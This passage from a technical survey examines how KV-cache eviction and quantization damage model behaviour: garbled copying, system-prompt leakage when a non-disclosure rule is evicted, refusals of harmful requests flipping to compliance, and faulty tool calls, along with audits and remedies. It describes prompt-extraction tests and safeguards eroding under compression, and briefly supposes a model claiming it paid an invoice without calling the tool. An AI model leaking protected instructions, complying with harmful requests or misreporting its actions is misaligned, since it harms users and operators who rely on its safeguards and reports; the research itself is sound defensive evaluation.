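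Dong's remedy, KVFetch, keeps a 4-bit copy of rare strings outside the main cache. When the model's attention moves steadily forward through the text, as it does during copying, KVFetch brings back the next few tokens. This raised the score to 78.4, with total storage at 20.4% of the full cache. Giving the improved SnapKV 22.9% of the full cache instead raised its score only to 1.6. Rough copies of the right tokens helped far more than extra exact entries chosen in the usual way, which also fits the point about precision. KVFetch raised TOVA's score only from 0 to 3.2, probably because TOVA had lost the beginning of the identifier too.

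A model using a compressed cache may thus correctly name an invoice's sender but garble the invoice number. It is less clear how much of the total damage comes from broken copying. Dong blames broken copying for 86% of the gap to full-memory performance, but this counts the entire loss on every task that KVFetch improved, and KVFetch closed only about a third of the gap. The losses also depend on the setup. SnapKV averaged 50.3 on Dong's tasks with 20% of the cache retained, whereas Qiu and colleagues measured 86.3 with 25% retained on RULER prompts of the same length, using a different model and selection of tasks.

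The importance of cache entries can also shift while a model writes ordinary text. Many eviction methods score each entry by averaging the attention it gets from several recent tokens, which assumes that entries important now will stay important. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* while Llama-3.1-8B summarized a government report. They scored entries by the last 32 tokens, kept the top-scoring half, and measured what share of the total importance those entries held at each step. They defined importance as the attention weight times the size of the value's contribution. When they selected entries using a single recent token, the retained half held 92% of the importance on average, but the share fell as low as 34%. Averaging over all 32 tokens did not prevent such drops. The lowest share was 33%, and the share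 was below 50% at 65 steps.

Their method, DefensiveKV, scores each entry by the highest importance it has had instead of the mean. Suppose one entry has an importance of 0.40 for one of the 32 tokens and 0.01 for the others, while another has 0.03 throughout. The means are 0.022 and 0.030, so averaging favours the steady entry. The maxima are 0.40 and 0.03, so DefensiveKV favours the one that was briefly crucial. Because 32 tokens are a small sample, the method also sets a minimum. If an entry's highest score is below the average of these scores in its head, it gets the average. Formally, with I_{j,i} as the importance of entry i for recent token j, and n entries,

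$$\tilde R_i=\max_j I_{j,i},\qquad R_i=\max\left(\tilde R_i,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\tilde R_l\right).$$

In the summarization test, the lowest share of importance at any step rose from 33% to 61%. Across 18 data sets with 20% of the cache retained, DefensiveKV lost 4.8% of the full-memory quality, and a version that also divides the budget between layers lost 2.6%. The best earlier method lost 11.1%.

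These quality figures are averages, so they don't show how many individual requests still failed badly. The method also takes its "worst case" from only a short window of recent tokens. If none of those tokens attended to the digits of an invoice number, the digits' maximum score is as low as their mean score. DefensiveKV therefore offers no guarantee by itself, and a certified budget requires a separate statistical test.

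### Tokens at the edges of the prompt

Some tokens matter to almost every request. The beginning of a prompt usually contains the general instructions, and the end contains the user's question and the markers that trigger the model's reply. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, tested what happens when eviction methods can delete these tokens. The experiment used 162 LongBench questions, with prompts of about 1,900 tokens, and kept 256 cache entries, or 13%. Garcia then reserved a tenth of the entries for the first tokens and a tenth for the last, without enlarging the cache. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-3B's answers overlapped with the correct ones (F1, from 0 to 1).

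| Eviction policy | Edges unprotected | Edges protected |
|---|---|---|
| Least recently used token goes first | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| AdaKV | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| QUEST (current attention only) | 0.008 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| No eviction | 0.315 | – |

All seven policies failed almost completely without protection, but even random eviction recovered 80% of the full-memory score with it. The four attention-based policies scored identically because they ended up evicting the same tokens in this model, which has only two key-value heads per layer. When the least-recently-used policy ran without protection, about 95% of the model's four-token sequences were repetitions. Protecting both the beginning and the end mattered. The score was 0.175 when Garcia placed all 52 protected entries at the beginning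 and 0.191 when they were all at the end.

A small test on 30 prompts suggests why scoring by attention does not prevent this. The first token received about 75% of the attention that went to the beginning of the prompt, while the other tokens near the edges received less than half of what they would get if attention were spread evenly. Instructions and markers can apparently be essential even when they receive little attention.

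The collapse depends on how the policies are implemented. Garcia inspected the published code of H2O, SnapKV, AdaKV and QUEST and found that all four keep a window of recent tokens, which often contains the question, but none protects the first tokens by position. StreamingLLM is supposed to keep both the first four tokens and a recent window, so its near-total failure here is surprising and may reflect the test setup more than the method. In a follow-up on prompts of about 32,000 tokens, protecting both ends of the prompt did better than protecting the end alone, but all scores were at or below 0.02, too low to be conclusive.

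The benefit was also smaller in other settings. In a 27-billion-parameter model in which only a quarter of the layers have a growing cache, protecting the edges raised the score from 0.190 to 0.261, compared with 0.340 at full memory. On texts of about 64,000 tokens with 6% retained, it raised another model's score only from 0.098 to 0.112, compared with 0.282 at full memory. This precaution seems to use few resources, but it can't preserve a fact in the middle of a long document.

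### Several instructions in one prompt

A collapse on this scale would show up in any average, but a failure in which the model follows most of its instructions and ignores one is easier to miss. Chen and colleagues studied this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 IFEval prompts, using StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA, H2O and K-Norm, which evicts tokens with long key vectors. As they evicted more of the prompt, some types of instruction failed much sooner than others. With StreamingLLM, the model almost always obeyed an instruction to answer in a certain language when little of the prompt had been evicted, but when the prompt contained several instructions, it soon stopped obeying this one as more was evicted.

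Chen and colleagues see two reasons. Some instructions depend on a few crucial words, which makes them fragile even when they are alone in the prompt. Eviction methods can also remove far more tokens from one instruction than from another. The researchers' main example is a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation. It combined a task instruction from IFEval with a rule against disclosing the prompt's instructions. They compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model to repeat everything in it. They measured disclosure by how much of the task instruction appeared in the reply.

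When the non-disclosure rule came first, the models still did the task well even after heavy eviction, but they soon began to reveal their instructions. A test of task performance alone would have missed these leaks. The share of tokens retained from each part of the instructions explains much of the leakage. StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which leaked the most, evicted far more of the rule than of the task.

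The effect of order is easy to see in a made-up case. Suppose the rule has 80 tokens and the task 40, and StreamingLLM keeps 60 of the 120, the first four and the last 56:

| Order | Rule retained | Task retained |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then task | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Task first, then rule | 60 − 4 = 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the instructions, the models got much worse at the task. The results did not simply reverse, however, and they varied with the method and the model. SnapKV and H2O tended to favour the later instruction. The researchers hypothesise that SnapKV does so because it scores tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, and H2O because tokens tend to attend to others nearby. TOVA kept more of the non-disclosure rule in either order, which they suggest may be due to the rule's commanding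 tone.

Disclosure did not simply increase as memory shrank. It rose, reached a peak and then fell, because a leak requires two things: the rule must fail, and enough of the secret text must survive for the model to repeat it. If one treats the two as independent, the chance of a leak is the product of their probabilities, as in these invented figures:

| Cache retained | Rule fails | Secret text survives | Leak |
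|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| 10% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Budgets in between need their own tests, because an operator who tested only the largest and the smallest would conclude that the risk is low throughout. The low figure at 10% does not show that the model is safe, since by then it has lost both the rule and the task. Other failures may also peak at a middle budget if they require the model to lose a restriction but keep the ability to violate it.

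### Protected tokens and fair eviction

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which enlarges the cache. The first is to protect chosen tokens. They marked the words that forbid disclosure and prescribe a refusal, kept those in every case, and let the usual method choose the rest. The second, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens and keep b_X and b_Y of them, then

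$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}.$$

In the made-up case above, the rule would keep about 40 of its tokens and the task about 20, regardless of their order. The usual method still selects which tokens to keep within each instruction. For methods that score by attention, only tokens from the same instruction count towards the score, so the later instruction doesn't affect which of the earlier one's tokens are kept.

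To compare the remedies, the researchers averaged each one's gain in task accuracy and its reduction in disclosure, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean of this combined improvement when 30% to 60% of the cache remained.

| Method | Protected tokens: Llama 3 | Protected tokens: Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction: Llama 3 | Fair eviction: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
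| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Both remedies helped StreamingLLM a great deal, which makes sense because it strongly favours recent text. Most of the other gains from fair eviction were small, and several were smaller than their variation between budgets. When the researchers also included milder compression, fair eviction made K-Norm on Qwen2.5 slightly worse. K-Norm already divided the cache most evenly of all the methods, yet it was poor at following instructions, so an equal share of the cache does little good if the method keeps the wrong words.

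Protecting tokens requires someone to know in advance which words matter. The protected words also take up cache space, and in this experiment they no longer fitted when less than 30% of the cache remained. Garcia's rule of protecting the edges doesn't require this knowledge, but with 256 entries it covers only 26 tokens at each end, fewer than the non-disclosure rule contains. Fair eviction requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends, and it gives them all equal importance, while a company may prefer to give a safety rule more than its proportional share. Chen and colleagues tested versions between ordinary and fair eviction, and full fairness was usually among the best, but only for the balance between disclosure and task performance.

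The experiments compressed a fixed system prompt before the conversation began. They did not cover eviction during generation, when new text keeps arriving and its boundaries may be unclear. Protecting tool descriptions in a long prompt in the same way might help, but a refusal learned in training doesn't come from words in the prompt that could be protected.

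## When does compression change what a model refuses?

A refusal learned in training still depends on the keys and values the model computes from the request, so rounding or deleting them can make the model comply.

### Counting refusal flips

The refusal-flip rate is the share of requests refused at full memory that the model complies with after compression:

$$F=\frac{\text{requests refused at full memory and complied with after compression}}{\text{requests refused at full memory}}$$

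Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, use the flip rate as their main measure. This is the share of requests the original model refused that the compressed model complies with. With an uncompressed cache, Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those 328, a flip rate of 15.2%. Dividing by all 520 requests would give only 9.6%, because they include 192 that the model had not refused in the first place. The choice of denominator matters most for models that refuse few requests. If a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests and compression flips 10 of them, the flip rate is 50%, but dividing by all 100 requests gives 10%.

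The overall refusal rate hides lost refusals even more, because new refusals offset them. Mistral's rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9% because the model also began to refuse 44 requests it had previously complied with. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, a 3-bit cache raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.3% to 76.6%, even though the model stopped refusing 12.0% of the requests it had originally refused.

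### How the judge's errors enter

An automatic judge usually decides whether a reply is a refusal. Let α be the share of true refusals that it labels as compliance, and β the share of compliant replies that it labels as refusals. If the judge is right about the full-memory replies, the measured flip rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}}=(1-\beta)\,F+\alpha\,(1-F).$$

Xu and colleagues labelled replies with WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, and had two people label 200 replies without knowing which model or setting had produced them. WildGuard mislabelled 6 of 132 refusals (α ≈ 4.5%) and 6 of 68 compliant replies (β ≈ 8.8%). At these error rates, a true flip rate of zero would be measured as 4.5%, and a true rate of 90% as 82.5%. The measured rate was below 1% for several models, so WildGuard must mislabel clear refusals much less often than 4.5% of the time. Replacing its labels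 with human ones changed four of the main results by at most 0.3 points, but 200 replies from four models are too few to estimate a rate near 1% precisely.

Garbled replies can make a more heavily damaged model look safer, because the annotators had to label them as refusals and WildGuard often does the same. Quantizing only the keys of Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits flipped 18 refusals, while quantizing the values too flipped only 8. In the 16 cases that flipped only when the keys alone were quantized, quantizing the values as well cut the average reply from 1,137 characters to 76 and made it far less coherent.

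Judges that look for stock phrases such as "I cannot" tend to err in the other direction, by missing refusals that are worded differently. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler, and evicted all of the cache except the first four tokens and the most recent 30%. The share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a trained classifier counted 99.0% of replies as refusals before eviction and 99.5% after. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed. Most of these replies gave no help but didn't use a standard phrase. On a set of official HarmBench requests, however, even the classifier's count of refusals fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

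### Eleven models with a quantized cache

Xu and colleagues tested eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest, IFEval and a set of 63 they wrote themselves. They quantized the KV cache but not the weights. Within each layer, all components of a token's key shared one scale, and all components of its value shared another. The table shows refusal-flip rates on AdvBench. "Onset" is the highest tested precision (8, 4, 3 or 2 bits) at which more than 10% of refusals flipped, and the last column compares perplexity at that precision with perplexity with the uncompressed cache.

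| Model | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Onset | Perplexity at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 4 bits | 6,900× |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 4 bits | 1.03× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 4 bits | 1.10× |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 3 bits | 9.1× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 3 bits | 4.9× |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 3 bits | 1.26× |
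| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 2 bits | 254× |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 2 bits | 335× |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 2 bits | 9.9× |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 2 bits | 3,900× |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 2 bits | 2,700× |

No precision below 8 bits was safe for every model. On AdvBench, standard measures missed the loss of refusals in only a few models, although Xu and colleagues call this failure silent. Mistral-7B is the clearest case, and Mixtral and Yi-9B lost refusals after fairly small rises in perplexity. In the other eight models, perplexity had risen about fivefold or more by the time refusals began to fail. On the researchers' own prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B was already losing refusals at 6 bits, but its perplexity had jumped from 6.5 to 1,803, so an operator who checked perplexity would have rejected that setting. Perplexity can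 also rise sharply when few refusals are lost. Llama's rose from 6.4 to 31.0 at 3 bits, but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped.

HarmBench reveals more silent failures. At 4 bits, Yi-9B lost 11.3% of its refusals on HarmBench while its perplexity was 1.03 times the full-memory value, and DeepSeek lost 13.3% at 1.09 times. Some of the requests they stopped refusing were probably borderline to begin with. Even at 8 bits, where perplexity didn't change, Mixtral lost 12 of its 120 refusals.

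AdvBench requests are short, but operators compress the cache mainly for long texts. The researchers therefore put 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler before 100 of the requests. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 91% to 100% of its refusals and Mistral lost 1.5% to 13.8%, but the losses did not increase steadily with length.

### Simulated and real storage

Most of these experiments simulate quantization by rounding each number and immediately converting it back to 16 bits. To check the simulation, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen-2.5-7B's cache as real low-precision numbers and sent the model 19 harmful requests that it had refused with an uncompressed cache. With 8-bit integers, the model complied with one request, the same one as in the simulation, and with 4-bit integers it refused none.

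They also ran Qwen in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, of which it refused 99 at full memory. vLLM's 8-bit caches use floating-point numbers (FP8), which come in two formats:

| Cache format | Refusal flips | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, e5m2 | 30 of 99 | 30.3% | 22.1–40.0% |
| FP8, e4m3 | 7 of 99 | 7.1% | 3.5–13.9% |
| Simulated 8-bit, evenly spaced levels | 1 of 515 | 0.2% | – |

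The formats differ in how finely they divide large numbers. Near 100, e5m2 can store 96 or 112 but nothing in between, and e4m3 can store 96 or 104. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels over a range of 100 are 0.39 apart. Describing a cache only as "8-bit" is therefore too vague for a safety test.

The scale may have mattered too. According to vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* documentation, all scales are 1.0 unless the operator calibrates them, and the developers recommend calibrating on a data set. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they calibrated theirs. They also ran this test only on Qwen-2.5-7B, the most fragile of their models, so 30.3% is not a typical failure rate for FP8 caches.

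### A large channel can erase a small one

Xu and colleagues trace the failures to the scales, which set the size of the rounding steps. A channel is one component of the key or value vectors, and a few channels, called outliers, have much larger ranges than the rest. Suppose an outlier runs from 0 to 100 and a channel that matters for refusal runs from 0 to 2. A 4-bit number has 16 levels, and so 15 steps. If the two channels share a scale, each step is 100/15 = 6.67, and every value in the smaller channel rounds to zero. If the smaller channel has its own scale, each step is 2/15 = 0.133, and 1.5 becomes 1.47.

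A separate scale helps much less if the channel that matters for refusal is an outlier. If that channel's range is 95, its steps shrink only from 6.67 to 6.33.

The experiments support part of this account. When the researchers quantized only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B to 3 bits, 82.9% of its AdvBench refusals flipped with a shared scale, compared with 21.4% with separate scales. At 4 bits across all layers, quantizing only the keys flipped 475 of 515 refusals, while quantizing only the values flipped 3.

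These results show that shared scales cause much of the damage, but not that refusal has its own channels, because the same rounding also harms other abilities. Qwen's pass rate on IFEval, for example, fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits. The researchers estimate that refusal signals are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the model's internal state as a whole, but this depends on an assumption about how weak those signals are.

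A more direct test measured rounding error along the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average internal states for harmful and harmless requests. This error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral, but Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large as Mistral's, which accounts for most of the difference. The explanation also fits the vLLM results poorly, because floating-point numbers keep small values fairly precise even when another channel is very large.

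*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by the same researchers, argues that a model's later training, rather than its architecture, determines where in the model refusal is located. The evidence for this is weak because the eleven released models differ in size and design as well as training, which makes the causes hard to separate.

### Per-Channel Reduction and the four-step audit

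To choose a remedy, Xu and colleagues measure how much separate scales help in the layer where quantization does the most damage. They call the result Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

$$\text{PCR}=1-\frac{F_{\text{separate scales}}}{F_{\text{shared scale}}}$$

In Qwen's first layer, a shared scale flipped 33 refusals from their own prompt set and separate scales flipped 15, so PCR is 1 − 15/33 = 54.5%. The researchers distinguish three failure modes:

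- In "outlier-crushes-safety", large channels wipe out smaller ones that matter for refusal. PCR is high, and finer scales should help.
- In "outlier-as-safety", the channels that matter for refusal are themselves outliers. PCR is low, and the model needs higher precision in the affected layers.
- In "multi-layer dilution", the damage is spread over many layers, so repairing one of them is not enough.

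None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, the cut-off for outlier-as-safety, so that mode remains largely a prediction. The full audit takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor:

1. Quantize one layer at a time, with the others at 16 bits, and count refusal flips on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the most flips is the critical layer.
2. Count the layers that flip more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals. Four or more above 20% indicate a risk of multi-layer dilution.
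3. Compare shared and separate scales in the critical layer on 20 prompts and calculate PCR.
4. Choose the remedy. Below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, combine 16-bit layers with finer scales elsewhere. Above 70%, use finer scales alone if few layers are affected, and both remedies if many are.

The finer scales are usually "Group-64", which means one scale for every 64 channels. The table shows the effect on AdvBench for the nine models in the main comparison. Recovery is the share of the flips that the remedy prevented.

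| Model | PCR | Cache | Remedy | Flips before | Flips after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 4-bit | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 2-bit | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 2-bit | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 3-bit | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 3-bit | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
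| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 3-bit | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.9% | 4-bit | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 4-bit | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 4-bit | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | too few flips |

The choice of remedy matters. Group-64 would have left Qwen at 88.2%, and keeping the first two layers at 16 bits would have left Gemma at 79.2%. Most remedies add 3% to 7% to the size of the compressed cache, but Phi's adds 47%. Keeping more layers at 16 bits can do harm. Qwen lost 3 refusals with its first three layers at 16 bits, but 30 with its first four. Operators can try such combinations in vLLM, which has a setting that keeps chosen layers at their original precision.

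### How reliable is the audit?

Twenty prompts are often too few to calculate PCR. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 20 refused AdvBench requests for each of five models. PCR was undefined in 54% of the samples for Llama and 96% for Gemma, because no refusals in those samples flipped even with a shared scale. For Mistral, the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers recommend adding prompts when the estimate is too uncertain to choose a remedy.

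Testing more prompts doesn't always lead to the right choice, though. On all of AdvBench, Qwen's PCR was 74.2%, not 54.5%, but only two of its layers exceeded 20% flips. Under the rules, it would get only Group-64, which prevents 2.4% of the flips. The cut-offs also come from models in the study, and the researchers did not always follow them. With a PCR of 50%, Yi-9B should have had some 16-bit layers, but they used only Group-64.

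Xu and colleagues report that PCR correctly predicted the direction of the effect for every model. That is a fairly easy test, because finer scales rarely make matters worse. PCR was less useful for predicting how much a remedy would help. At 2 bits, KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, prevented similar shares of flips in DeepSeek (22.1%) and Qwen (22.5%), although their PCRs were 87.5% and 54.5%.

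OLMo-2-7B provides better evidence because it was not used to develop the method. Its PCR was 100%, and Group-64 cut the flip rate from 58.0% to zero on 200 new requests. Here too, 20 prompts produced no flips, so the researchers had to use all 63 of their own. An operator can use the audit to find a promising remedy but has to measure flips again after applying it.

### Refusing harmless requests

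A compressed model that refuses everything has a refusal-flip rate of zero, so a safety test also needs harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Yi-9B refused 2.0% of the safe requests with its full cache and 85.2% with a 2-bit cache. With the 2-bit cache, it also complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused with the full cache. It had largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Its perplexity had risen from 5.3 to 225, so many of the refusals may have been nonsense that WildGuard mislabelled.

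Milder compression can make a model refuse more safe requests, which a test with only harmful requests would miss. At 3 bits, Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest requests rose from 7.6% to 30.4%, while its refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests rose from 93.1% to 96.3%.

Qwen's results are harder to explain because, at 4 bits, it refused 97.2% of the safe requests in XSTest but only 10.0% of the harmful ones in AdvBench. A model that still interpreted requests correctly would be unlikely to do that. Its replies may have been incoherent, and WildGuard may have labeled them based mainly on the prompt. But the human annotators, who had to count nonsense as refusal, still found a flip rate of 90.5%, which is evidence against this explanation. Qwen's 90.3% flip rate is therefore strong evidence that the model breaks down, but weaker evidence that it gives useful help with harmful requests.

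### AnchorKV, a remedy for eviction

Eviction can weaken refusals by removing more of a safety rule than of other instructions. Chen and colleagues found this kind of uneven loss in system prompts, and *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) offers a similar explanation for lower safety scores under heavy compression. Refusals learned in training can also fail. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests that another model had reworded to get past refusals. They compressed the model's memory with FastKV, which passes only the tokens with the most attention on to the later layers. Llama failed to refuse 29.9% of the requests with full memory and 63.2% when FastKV kept 25% of the tokens.

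AnchorKV changes which tokens FastKV keeps. Ni and Lao first average the keys in one layer over 312 harmful prompts, then subtract the average for harmless prompts with similar wording. The result, the "anchor", is a direction associated with harmful requests. Each token t then gets the score

$$s_t=a_t-\lambda\,\bar a\,\max(h_t-\theta,\,0),$$

where a_t is its importance according to FastKV, ā the average importance, h_t how strongly its key points along the anchor, θ a threshold between harmful and harmless prompts, and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose ā is 1, λ is 10, and a token with importance 0.9 exceeds the threshold by 0.3. Its score is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so it now ranks below an unpenalized token with importance 0.5. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest importance are exempt.

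| λ | Harmful requests not refused | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV alone) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

Setting λ = 10 greatly increases refusals with little loss in general quality (the full cache scores 49.2 on LongBench). Stronger penalties backfire, which Ni and Lao attribute to losing tokens that carry the prompt's main content.

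The refusal results come from one model and one random seed, and the researchers counted refusals by keyword. Chen, Zhou and colleagues showed that this method can miss many refusals under eviction, so part of the drop from 68% to 13% could be a change in how the model words its refusals. LongBench is also a weak test of over-refusal because it doesn't focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

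It is also unclear why the penalty works. Ni and Lao attribute the original failures partly to evicting words that reveal a request is harmful, yet the penalty makes those words more likely to be evicted. Also, if FastKV keeps only 25% of the tokens, the exempt 30% fill all the places that the score decides, so the penalty has no effect. Since the results do change with λ, the experiments must have kept more tokens or exempted fewer.

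## How do tool calls and structured outputs break?

Many applications pass a model's output to another program instead of a person. The program may look up a customer, edit a file or pay an invoice. It acts on whatever it receives, so a single wrong digit can do more damage than a badly written paragraph.

### What can go wrong in a call

An operator who gives a model tools puts a schema for each one in the prompt. The schema lists the tool's name, its purpose, and the name and type of each argument. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, usually JSON, a notation for labelled values. Software parses the call, checks it against the schema, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.

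Suppose a model has to pay an invoice for €1,250. The schema asks for a payee, a positive number as the amount, and a currency from a short list. With its full cache, the model writes:

```json
{"tool": "send_payment",
 "arguments": {"payee": "V-2047", "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "EUR"}}
```

With a compressed cache, it writes:

```json
{"tool": "send_payment",
 "arguments": {"payee": "V-2047", "amount": 12500.00, "currency": "EUR"}}
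```

Both calls parse and satisfy the schema. A €10,000 maximum in the schema would block the second call but allow a payment of €1,520. This example is invented, but Dong's copying experiments show that a model with a reduced cache can start a long identifier correctly and then garble the rest.

A wrong value is one of five ways in which a call can fail:

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
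|---|---|---|
| No call | The model reports that it has paid the invoice but calls nothing | A log of tool calls |
| Output does not parse | A closing brace is missing | The JSON parser |
| Schema violation | The amount is "twelve hundred" | The schema check |
| Wrong tool | The model calls a refund tool | The list of available tools, if the tool is not on it; otherwise a check of the result |
| Wrong value | The amount is 12500.00 | A comparison with the invoice |

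Parsing and schema checks detect none of the failures in the first and last rows, so the share of valid calls is an incomplete measure of quality, even though it is easy to compute automatically.

### Valid calls and completed tasks

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures directly in *TRACE*. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling benchmark, in which the model operates a simulated file system, messaging services and a vehicle. Before each turn, they restored the correct state by replaying the benchmark's reference calls. They then ran the model's calls and the reference calls in separate copies of the environment. A turn succeeded if both copies ended in the same state, even if the model had made different calls.

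The table shows the share of successful turns with a quantized KV cache. The weights stayed at 16 bits.

| KV cache | Reduction in size | Standard prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 16 bits | none | 49.2% | 40.3% |
| All at 4 bits | 4.0× | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| Half at 4 bits, half at 2 | 5.3× | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| All at 2 bits | 8.0× | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The model failed about half of the standard turns even with its full cache. Quantizing the whole cache to 4 bits lowered the success rate by two points. Reducing half of the prompt's cache further to 2 bits eliminated about two thirds of the remaining successes, and with the whole cache at 2 bits, the model completed roughly one turn in 386.

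Luo and colleagues next looked for the smallest cache that would lose no more than 10% relative to the 4-bit version. When they measured loss by whether the output was legal, they chose a 4.4-fold reduction, which lost 5.8% of the legal outputs but 12.6% of the successful turns, or about 23 out of 182. When they measured loss by task success, the 10% limit ruled out any compression beyond 4 bits. With a 20% limit, the setting chosen for legality lost 30.8% of the successful turns. A 14-billion-parameter model also lost 15.5% of its successful turns at a setting that had passed the 10% legality test.

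### Which tool descriptions does a turn need?

Tool schemas made up 92% of the standard prompts and 79% of the long ones. Each turn offered about 28 tools, but the reference calls used 1.7 on average. Luo and colleagues therefore removed the schema of every tool the reference calls did not use, which shrank the prompt's cache by 77% to 86%. As a control, they kept the same number of schemas, chosen at random.

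| Model and prompts | Success with all schemas | Change with only the used tools' schemas | Change with random schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 49.2% | +1.3 points | −43.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, long | 40.3% | +3.2 points | −35.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 49.5% | +1.3 points | −43.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, long | 43.2% | +1.3 points | −40.6 points |

Most of the cache was unnecessary on any given turn. The random control fails because a tool picked at random from 28 is the needed one less than 4% of the time. The 7B model's small gains are within the margin of error, so they don't show that removing schemas helps.

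The finding of "no harm" also holds only on average here. With the unused schemas removed, the 7B model failed 7.8% of the standard turns it had previously got right, averaged over tasks, but new successes on other turns offset these failures. Luo and colleagues attribute the changes to small variations in decoding, but such changes can still put a user's file in the wrong folder.

The experiment relied on the reference calls, which a deployed system doesn't have. The researchers' practical method, TRACE, has a smaller model read the request and choose the tools, and it adds a statistical guarantee on the expected loss. TRACE kept 17% of the standard prompt's cache and lost 4.7 points, while versions of the eviction methods H2O and SnapKV that kept 20% lost 25.9 and 21.7 points. Part of the difference comes from cutting schemas into pieces. Using SnapKV's scores to select whole schemas reduced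 its loss to 10.2 points. These comparisons are approximate because the eviction methods ran on different attention software, with a lower baseline.

When the smaller model chose five tools, its selection included every tool in the reference calls on only 63% of turns. It mostly missed tools that the request implied but didn't mention, such as the command to change directory that may be needed before moving a file into a new folder. TRACE also builds the cache from a prompt without the unwanted schemas. Deleting them from an existing cache could have different effects, because the remaining entries would already contain information from the deleted text.

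### Twice as many wrong tools, almost the same score

Quantizing the weights can damage tool use too, and the final score may not show it. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models as customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer. They quantized the weights to 4 bits and left the KV cache at 16 bits. At each precision, they ran each model through 114 tasks four times, for 456 episodes.

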